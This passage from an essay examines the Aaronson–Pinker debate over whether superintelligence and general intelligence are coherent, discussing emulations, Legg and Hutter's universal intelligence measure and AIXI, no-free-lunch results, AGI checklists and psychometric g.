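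Aaronson also needs a closer copy than Chalmers does. Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of human behaviour, which may well be enough to match an average person, but Aaronson needs the copy to keep whatever made Einstein better than other physicists. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that emulations could turn out humanlike without being copies of anyone. Such an emulation might satisfy Chalmers, but it wouldn't discover relativity in the time expected of a sped-up Einstein.

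Chalmers lists the philosophers and scientists who would resist his argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal mathematical systems that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block accepted that a machine might, but denied that the emulation would therefore have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour.

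Aaronson could have done the same. His example concerns only what the machine would say, so he has to assume only that a computer could produce the same words, not that thinking *is* computation. Searle could grant the first assumption while insisting that the machine understood nothing about relativity.

Penrose's view of the brain is a more serious problem for Aaronson. Chalmers points out that even Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system, though one that relies on non-computable quantum processes, and that we could perhaps build artificial systems that use the same processes. That reply may save human-level AI, but it helps Aaronson less, because he thought he could speed Einstein up on the grounds that Einstein's thinking is a computation. We might not be able to speed up a device that relied on a non-computable process.

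Sandro, a commenter on Aaronson's post, tried to close this gap with an argument from physics. A finite volume can hold only a finite amount of information, information in one form is equivalent to the same information in another, and a computer can calculate anything computable, including the mathematics that describes physical processes. It follows that a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does. Penrose would reject the assumption that the relevant physics is computable, and Sandro answers that there is no compelling evidence for Penrose's alternative. That seems to be the right reply, although it leaves the premise very likely rather than proven.

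### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

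The lone Einstein is a speed superintelligence. He exceeds the definition, which requires only a typical mind, so an emulated plumber running a thousand times faster would also qualify. Anyone who feels that the plumber shouldn't count as a superintelligence probably agrees with Chalmers about speed, and finds the Einstein example convincing because of Einstein's genius.

Aaronson's larger cast of thinkers makes a collective superintelligence out of speed superintelligences. Adding thinkers has different effects from speeding one up. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would take a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups do best at work they can divide up, and they lose time talking to one another. The guide suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence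 could do anything a collective one could, with a possible exception for the variety of knowledge and approaches that a group brings. For Aaronson's purposes, that variety is the main reason to have a group, since speeding up Einstein would not give him Jane Austen's knowledge or approach.

The definition of a collective superintelligence also helps with Alex's question about science. Today's scientific community is presumably one of the current cognitive systems that a collective superintelligence must vastly outstrip, so it doesn't qualify as one. A billion fast processes with the talents of Tao and Witten might vastly outstrip it, even if they were organised the same way.

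Neither the lone Einstein nor the community is a quality superintelligence, but Aaronson described one in July. He set aside "mere memory or calculation speed" and imagined a mind that exceeded von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Emulation can't show that this is possible, because no such brain has existed to copy. Aaronson argued instead from evolution. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all kept the human brain small, and algebraic number theory didn't help our ancestors survive. He saw no reason to think that a brain with this history is anywhere near the limit of what physics allows. This is plausible, but he had chosen the Einstein example to avoid relying on this kind of claim.

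Bostrom thinks each of the three forms could produce the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. A community of fast Einsteins might design a mind with deeper insight than any of its members. But this would work only if a great deal of fast human thinking were enough to find the design, and the example can't show that.

### Recognising a thing without defining it

Pinker said that Aaronson had brought up Einstein "to procrastinate having to define" superintelligence. That is true, but putting off a definition isn't always a fault. Someone who doubts that a bird can outweigh a man can look at an ostrich, even if nobody present can define "bird". In July, Aaronson likewise claimed only that an AI could do certain things that would make him say somebody had achieved superintelligence.

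Aryeh Englander gave a sufficient condition of this kind in a comment on the July post. He imagined a system at least as good as the best humans at long-term planning, scientific research, engineering and manipulating people, which could also copy itself millions of times or run much faster than we do. He couldn't see what the coherence of "AGI" had to do with whether such a system was likely.

Chalmers avoids defining intelligence in a different way, by replacing it with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* amplifies itself, as programming ability might. Whoever has more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. *H* is something we care about, such as a particular reasoning ability, which increases when *G* increases enough. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, *G* will keep growing and *H* will grow with it. Anyone who uses this argument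 still has to show that the two capacities behave as described.

An example of a possible superintelligence can't be used to measure how far we are from building one. In June, Aaronson allowed that all progress in AI so far might have taken us 0 per cent, or perhaps 0.00001 per cent, of the way to superintelligence. Even a joking percentage assumes that there is a total distance to measure against, and a single example doesn't establish one. The debate began with the question of whether larger versions of GPT-3 would be steps toward AGI, so Pinker was entitled to ask for more than an example.

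Whether a superintelligence would be recognized also depends on who is judging. Aaronson's premise was that "pretty much any of us" would call the fast Einstein superintelligent, but Pinker and Alex both declined to. Two objectors are too few to show how common the objection is, but they do show that the premise isn't obvious. Aaronson's best case for recognition is about Jane Austen. A simulated Austen writes *Pride and Prejudice*, then *Emma*, then a thousand unknown novels. A jury of literary scholars, raised in seclusion in a library that lacks only Austen, finds the new books as good as the originals or better, without knowing which are which. The scholars don't need a definition of great fiction, but they must be competent and agree with one another.

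People might not agree on whether Einstein was right about politics. Pinker quoted his call for a world government as an example of his limitations, but a commenter called Ken defended it as an obvious truth, arguing that rival states with nuclear weapons will sooner or later use them. Physics is easier to judge, and general relativity is the easiest case because we already know that Einstein got it right.

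The difficulty is worst for quality superintelligence. In the July comments, James Cross suggested that people might be like apes trying to understand human speech, who grasp some of it but miss most. If so, the most superintelligent machine would be the hardest for people to recognise as superintelligent. We might still notice its effects, such as the disappearance of a disease, without understanding how it found the cure.

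### Four meanings of "coherent"

The July argument involved four senses of "coherent". Aaronson used it to mean recognisable. Pinker first used it to mean physically realisable, then clarified that he meant that a term corresponds to a single actual phenomenon. The fourth sense is only that a term has a meaning.

The square circle helps separate what a term means from whether we would recognise an example. Pinker objected that anyone could claim to recognise a square circle, and he specified that it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point the same distance from the centre. He compared Aaronson's test to that of Potter Stewart, the American judge who said of pornography that he knew it when he saw it, and thought it a poor criterion for science because it combines the subjective with the hypothetical. Aaronson conceded that one could call the square circle a perfectly coherent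 concept that logic prevents from applying to anything. But he imagined an employee whose boss wants one on his desk by the morning, and who would have to ask whether four arcs that meet at corners would do, or perhaps a circle in the "1-norm".

The 1-norm measures distance as a taxi covers it on a grid of streets, by adding the distance across to the distance up. The points at distance 1 from the centre are those where |*x*| + |*y*| = 1. They include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and together they form a square standing on one corner. It has four equal perpendicular sides, and every point on it is the same distance from the centre. So Pinker's seemingly impossible description fits a real figure once somebody specifies how to measure distance. Aaronson used the example to defend his own use of "coherent", but it is also a rather good argument for Pinker's habit of asking for definitions.

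Both men agreed that we could recognise a perpetual motion machine. We would have to check that it gave out energy while taking none in, because a wheel that has turned for a year may have a battery in its axle. We know to check this because we have a theory of energy. We have no comparable theory for checking a supposed superintelligence. But people recognised fire for thousands of years before anyone could explain burning, so we may still be able to recognise a superintelligence without a theory.

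Neither comparison shows that superintelligence is impossible, because Pinker named no law of logic or physics that rules it out. Peter Gerdes, another commenter, suggested more charitably that Pinker may have thought superintelligence was like magic, in that we can say what it would look like (people perform rituals and things happen) but can't give a remotely plausible account of the physical laws that would produce it. That reading is sensible, but the simulated Einstein comes with a neuron-by-neuron account of how he works.

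Pinker's remaining claim is that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single phenomenon. That could also be true of words for things that plainly exist. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and submarines, which share no mechanism, and people still build both. Aaronson replied that nuclear bombs and computers also corresponded to nothing in the world when people first imagined them. This is a good answer to the complaint that superintelligence doesn't exist, but it doesn't address whether superintelligence is a single phenomenon.

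Aaronson's argument requires a superintelligence to be recognisable and physically possible, but it doesn't require intelligence to be a single phenomenon. An emulation would copy all of Einstein's mental mechanisms, whether he had one or a thousand. Pinker relies on intelligence not being a single phenomenon to support his view that larger models are not accumulating a quantity called intelligence. But that premise doesn't establish his prediction that we will almost certainly never meet a superintelligence, any more than we will meet Superman. That prediction requires a superintelligence to be impossible, too difficult, or not worth the trouble. His other July example, the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner that people in the 1960s expected, suits the prediction much better than a square circle does, because such a vacuum cleaner is physically possible and we still don't have one.

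## Whether a formal definition of general intelligence exists

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula that scores the general intelligence of any agent, living or artificial. It also identified the ideal agent that would score highest, which Hutter had described in earlier work. This normative model of general intelligence was already in print when Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined one.

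Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Pinker's definition is nearly the same, but with one goal and one environment. He took the variety of goals and environments to mean that there are many intelligences, while Legg and Hutter summed an agent's performance across them into a single measure.

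### The universal intelligence measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

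The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
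- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some agreed computer, called the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

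Legg and Hutter limit the total reward, so they don't have to decide how far ahead an agent should look. The usual alternative is to make later rewards count for less. But if each step's reward counts for 95 per cent of the one before, an agent effectively plans only about 20 steps ahead, which is too few for some tasks.

The weights are harder to justify. E is infinite, so its environments can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody says 10. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 58 for *k* = 1 to 5. If simple environments have more weight, agents that favor simple explanations will tend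 to score well.

Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence that rewards bets that are good on average, even if they sometimes lose. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who is still saying no survives. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer.

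Legg and Hutter also considered how some familiar kinds of agent would score on the formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, since it would pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Both results fit the idea that general intelligence depends on breadth. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they wondered whether people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If they don't, the measure differs greatly from ordinary usage, in which people are the standard example of general intelligence.

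### AIXI

The ideal agent is called AIXI. It works like this:

1. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>.
2. After each observation and reward, it lowers the weight of the hypotheses that made them unlikely and drops any that ruled them out.
3. It considers every possible way the future could go, under every remaining hypothesis, for each action it could take.
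4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, and then goes back to step 2.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI uses the same weights as the measure. It therefore does what a normative model is supposed to do. AIXI also starts out knowing nothing, so the man with the banknotes would shoot it, and the definition avoids one of Pinker's complaints, that people imagine AGI as clairvoyant.

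But nobody can build it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, step 3 would take impossibly long. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no regularity, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. But if mathematicians defined "random" as "passes these particular tests", somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them.

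That is a fair defence of an uncomputable definition, but it leaves universal intelligence much less useful than probability theory, Pinker's model of a normative theory, which anyone with a pencil can use to check a guess about a medical test. Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random, treating each one as an environment, and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The C-Test, an older, related test, does work on people. They continue sequences of letters such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is "m"), and the questions are graded by a computable kind of complexity that also takes running time into account. But people taking the C-Test only have to spot patterns, without having to act on anything.

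AIXI's ignorance is also a practical handicap. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about it. Without that knowledge, AIXI would be unsafe driving a car.

### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B the reverse. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, and the scores are:

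- A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228
- B: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 0.9 ≈ 0.053

A looks about four times as intelligent as B, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Another reference machine might have a built-in command for something that the second environment needs and the first doesn't, swapping the two lengths. Then B scores 0.228 and A scores 0.053, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter wanted program length to provide weights that don't depend on anybody's culture or taste, which would have answered Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any such weights are arbitrary. In this example, the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

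This problem is limited, because any universal computer can imitate another by first running a translation program, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of that program. For a string whose shortest program runs to millions of bits, the difference hardly matters. But the environments with the shortest programs get most of the weight, and for them a few bits matter a lot. Three bits were enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

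In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter worked out how bad the effects of a poorly chosen universal prior could be in Hutter's own theory. They described their results as "entirely negative".

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, even a bad one. They design a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment with a trap in it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves as AIXI would otherwise have expected the world to behave. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 permanently, which they call "hell". An AIXI that uses this machine starts by assigning hell a high probability, so it follows the policy. The trap has no effect until the agent deviates, so AIXI never finds evidence against it while following the policy. It deviates only when it expects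 almost no reward from following the policy.

For example, suppose the task is to predict a series of bits and the policy gets only every third one right. An AIXI with the bad machine will keep getting a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

A pure predictor doesn't have this problem. If it starts with odd assumptions, it detects its mistakes and recovers, and changing the reference machine adds only a fixed number of errors. An agent, however, learns only about the things it tries. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same contrast.

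Two results follow for the measure of intelligence. Whatever reference machine we use for scoring, some AIXI built on another machine scores as close as we like to the lowest possible score. And for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as we like to the highest.

Leike and Hutter also undermined a fallback defense of AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They showed that every agent has this property, because for any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes its rival.

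These are worst cases. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and they didn't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. But nobody has defined a natural machine. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but somebody would still have to choose the ordinary one. The requirement might not even exclude the bad machines. A machine that keeps AIXI following the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run a program written for the ordinary machine. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

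So the formula can't give the objective ranking that Legg and Hutter hoped for. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a relative gold standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more skeptical. It supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

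### An agent outside its world

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that the formula treats AIXI as software that exchanges messages with a world it isn't part of. Bennett calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. A real system's success also depends on its hardware and environment, and changing either can turn success into failure. For example, the same chess program may win on a fast computer and run out of time on a slow one. Bennett concludes that claims about a system's success based on its software alone are pointless.

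Legg and Hutter were aware of part of this problem. They note that reward is an interpretation of the world, which in people happens inside the head. But if they gave an agent control of its own reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Keeping the reward outside the agent prevents that, but it also means that the formula describes a kind of agent that doesn't exist, one that nothing in the world can tamper with.

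Bennett proposes describing software, body and environment together, and calling one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This definition doesn't require weighting tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked, because neither system is more adaptable if each can complete a task the other can't.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to show that no method can be good at everything, which would undermine every definition of this kind. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996. In his setup, each item in a finite set has one of two labels, and a learner sees some of the labels and predicts the rest. Averaged equally over every possible labelling, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of the unseen labels right. Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search. Averaged equally over all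 possible problems, any two search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well after the same number of checks.

Three playing cards show why. Each is red or black, so there are eight possible arrangements. If you turn over two and both are red, two arrangements remain possible, one with a red third card and one with a black. The same holds for any first two cards, so every rule for guessing the third, such as repeating the last color or switching, is right in half of the eight arrangements.

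The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting all possible problems equally, and almost all of them are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows how rare patterns are. Of all bit strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible problems therefore mostly measures how well a learner does on data with no pattern to learn.

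Critics of the theorem, or at least of how people use it, say that its assumption of equal weights doesn't fit our world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided" and says that it seems absurd in any real situation, because our world is full of structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the equal weights with weights that favour simplicity, and proves that some learners then do better than others on average, though the algorithms it recommends are computable only in the limit. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the measure doesn't weight environments equally. They allow that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but they knew of none.

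This answer is enough to defend the possibility of a general learner. Such a learner needs a bias toward the kinds of pattern the world contains. Pinker could fairly say that this bias is part of a mechanism and will suit some worlds and not others. The free lunch also uses the same weights as universal intelligence, so what counts as simple still depends on the reference machine. In practice, this dependence matters less for learning from examples than for AIXI, because a learner can correct an unhelpful bias as it sees more examples.

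### How efficiently a system learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to Bennett, Chollet would call a system AGI if it could learn them at least as efficiently as a human.

Suppose two programs end up equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided nobody had built the game into it. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners to some extent, because a slow one misses rewards while it is learning. But it doesn't penalise a system for having built-in knowledge or using enormous amounts of computing. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They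 even accept that an unimaginably large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it worked in enough environments. The table would score low on Chollet's measure because it never learns anything.

This seems closer to what people mean when they say somebody is bright but hasn't studied. But the earlier difficulties remain. Bennett points out that Chollet's formal version also relies on Kolmogorov complexity and also treats intelligence as a property of software.

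Chollet also devised a set of puzzles, ARC, to test for the ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that people did not reliably prefer to use models with higher ARC scores. People may prefer a model because it is polite, so this doesn't show that ARC fails to measure intelligence. Dhar and her colleagues would rather stop measuring intelligence altogether. They define a model's "generality" as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution of tasks.

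The definition is clear and requires no hidden quantity called intelligence, but somebody has to choose the distribution, which amounts to choosing the weights. Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average isn't enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They add a second measure, which is high when a model's successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. A model that can do only the easiest tasks scores as highly general on this measure, so the measure makes sense only alongside a measure of capability.

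### Definitions by checklist

Another approach is to list the abilities that people have and check a machine against the list. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of an educated adult. They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a catalogue of human mental abilities that psychologists built up by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored as follows:

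| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores show that GPT-5 had caught up with an educated adult in mathematics and made no progress in storing new memories. The total is harder to interpret, because giving each domain 10 points is another choice of weights, as is choosing which domains to include. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of broad human abilities has 16 entries, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and the extra ones include touch, smell and the control of movement. People who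 do manual work would probably have kept some of those in the checklist.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the domain scores and changed only the way of averaging them. Fares Fourati objects that in an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. He thinks a mind is more like a machine whose weakest part limits the whole. He therefore uses a family of averages,

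M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>,

where the *s*'s are the domain scores and *n* is the number of domains. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores drag the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores means multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati's own score is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. (He gives GPT-5's original total as 58, not 57.)

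| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's score | 7 | 24 |

The same ten numbers therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI under one averaging method and less than a quarter of the way under another.

Fourati argues that his lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5, for example, scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on the second version of ARC, depending on how it was run. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the test's questions are and so has no reason to match its percentage progress towards AGI.

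Fourati's numbers also depend on how he handles zeros. A geometric mean is 0 if any of the scores is 0, and GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories. Fourati replaces every 0 with one millionth, which produces the 16. With a true zero the result would be 0, and if he had used 1 per cent instead it would be about 39. His general point, that a system which can't form memories is missing something important, doesn't depend on this arithmetic.

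### Doing without AGI as a goal

Some researchers think the field should stop looking for the right definition. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six "traps": people who use the same word wrongly think they agree; vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail; people treat choices about values as technical ones; money and luck determine which goals researchers adopt; developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for; and the discussion excludes people who ought to have a say. They want specific goals, several approaches at once, and a wider range of people choosing the goals.

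They give universal intelligence as an example of value judgements presented as if they were technical choices. Legg and Hutter did claim that their measure involves no subjective criteria, although they admitted in the same paper that the reference machine can affect the ranking. Giving a short abstract puzzle more weight than bringing up a child is also a judgement about what matters, even when it is written as an exponent. But the formula can still be useful, because one can state a choice of weights openly and see what follows from it.

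The recommendation about goals is much like Pinker's doubt that anyone needs one system for everything. But it is advice about research, and someone could follow it while believing that general intelligence is real. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define AGI. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a better goal than AGI but no easier to measure.

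### What Pinker asked for

Pinker's sentence in Aaronson's June post is false if read literally, because Legg and Hutter had already outlined a normative model, with an ideal performer and a scale for ranking all other agents. Aaronson didn't need to concede that he had no principled definition, since he could have used theirs.

Whether the model is good enough depends on how much one expects of it. The weights in universal intelligence come from outside the formula, but that isn't a defect in itself, because probability theory also needs outside inputs. In the medical test example, somebody had to find out how common the disease is before the theory could give an answer. However, nobody can count environments to find out which reference machine is right, the way a doctor can count patients. Two doctors who start with different guesses will also come to agree as they see more patients, whereas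 two AIXIs with different reference machines may never try the actions that would lead them to agree.

People can carry out the tests in the checklist definitions, by contrast, but the lists describe what educated adults can do rather than what an ideal performer would do. They would be no help in judging a machine that was better than people in ways nobody had thought to test. Chollet's measure is somewhere in between, since it describes what an ideal learner would be good at but uses humans as the benchmark for AGI.

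None of these definitions provides what Pinker more fundamentally wants, an account of intelligence as a mechanism "with a makeup that determines what it can and can't do". Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out how the agent works. An agent could score highly with one all-purpose learning method or with ten thousand special-purpose ones, so the formula can define "general intelligence" precisely without giving any reason to think it is one thing.

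## Whether people and AI systems show one general ability

Sarah Constantin asked Pinker, who defends *g*, why it shouldn't still be meaningful above the highest human scores. According to Aaronson, she argued that *g* accounts for much of the difference between people on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. She meant a *g* well above the human maximum, not an infinite one.

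### How psychologists extract *g*

People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, memory for digits or mental arithmetic, tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

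A psychologist can then boil the ten scores down to one number per person:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and add up each person's weighted scores.
3. Choose the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible from person to person.

The total is called the first principal component, and it is the simplest estimate of *g*. (Factor analysis, a related method, also allows for variation that is peculiar to each test.) If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the weights come out equal and the totals have a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The tests together have a variance of *k*, so the component's share is

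(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*.

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.47, the share is 52 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual human figure as 40 to 60 per cent. The formula shows that this percentage does little more than restate the average correlation, so it isn't separate evidence for a single ability.

Better evidence shows that *g* isn't a quirk of one exam. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts people's health and how well they do at work and in education. When psychologists build different sets of tests independently, the *g* from one set correlates above 0.95 with the *g* from another. Researchers have also found a general factor in mice and, as Ilić and Gignac mention, in orangutans, dogs and deer. These findings don't establish what produces *g*.

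### Why the scores correlate

Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought it had one cause, which he called mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that the cause was the speed or efficiency of neurons, or a particular network in the brain. If any of these explanations is right, some people have more of something that every test requires.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is roughly the correlation found in people. Process overlap theory is a related modern idea.

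Abilities might also start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, learns more arithmetic from books, and gets better at the reasoning that arithmetic needs. After fifteen years, her scores on all of these abilities will be high, even if they had no common cause at the start. Psychologists call this explanation mutualism.

All of these accounts predict a positive manifold, so finding one doesn't show which account is true. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric *g*", the component in the statistics, from "psychological *g*", a cause in the head that would explain it. Pinker accepts the statistics but thinks many features of the brain contribute to them.

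The difference matters for Constantin's question. If *g* is one quantity, such as neural speed, a machine could have more of it than any person. If minds are instead like the one Thomson imagined, a machine could still outdo everybody, but only by being better at most of a hundred separate things, and increasing one quantity wouldn't be enough.

### Cars and the pentathlon

In an answer that Aaronson posted in July, Pinker compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car, or to an athlete's total in the pentathlon. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems, and good swimmers are, on average, better than other people at fencing and shooting. But Pinker says that we learn "precisely nothing" from these correlations about how engines or bodies work, and that nobody would develop a new vehicle by imagining a rating far off the top of the scale.

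The car comparison supports him better than the pentathlete one. A car's engine and stereo are both good because somebody was willing to pay for a good car. Neither improves the other, and a manufacturer could put a superb engine in a car with no stereo. A pentathlete's fitness, by contrast, helps in several events. If people's test scores are like a pentathlete's, then *g* reflects something about the person, though it doesn't explain the underlying mechanism. Pinker seems to accept this, since he calls *g* "probably a global measure of neural fitness".

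In June he had used another comparison, horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move. The comparison is awkward for him, because engineers extended the unit from horses to locomotives, which are far more powerful than any horse and work on different principles. But horsepower is a unit of work done per second, which anyone can measure in a locomotive. IQ, the usual scale for *g*, only ranks a person against other people. Every 15 points above 100 is one standard deviation, so if scores follow the bell curve, about one person in a billion, or eight people in the world, has an IQ of 190 or higher. An IQ of 300 doesn't correspond to any place in the human population, so it has no meaning on this scale.

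So Pinker is right that *g* can't simply be extrapolated, although I wouldn't put the reason quite as he does.

 The missing scale is a stronger objection than the car ratings are.

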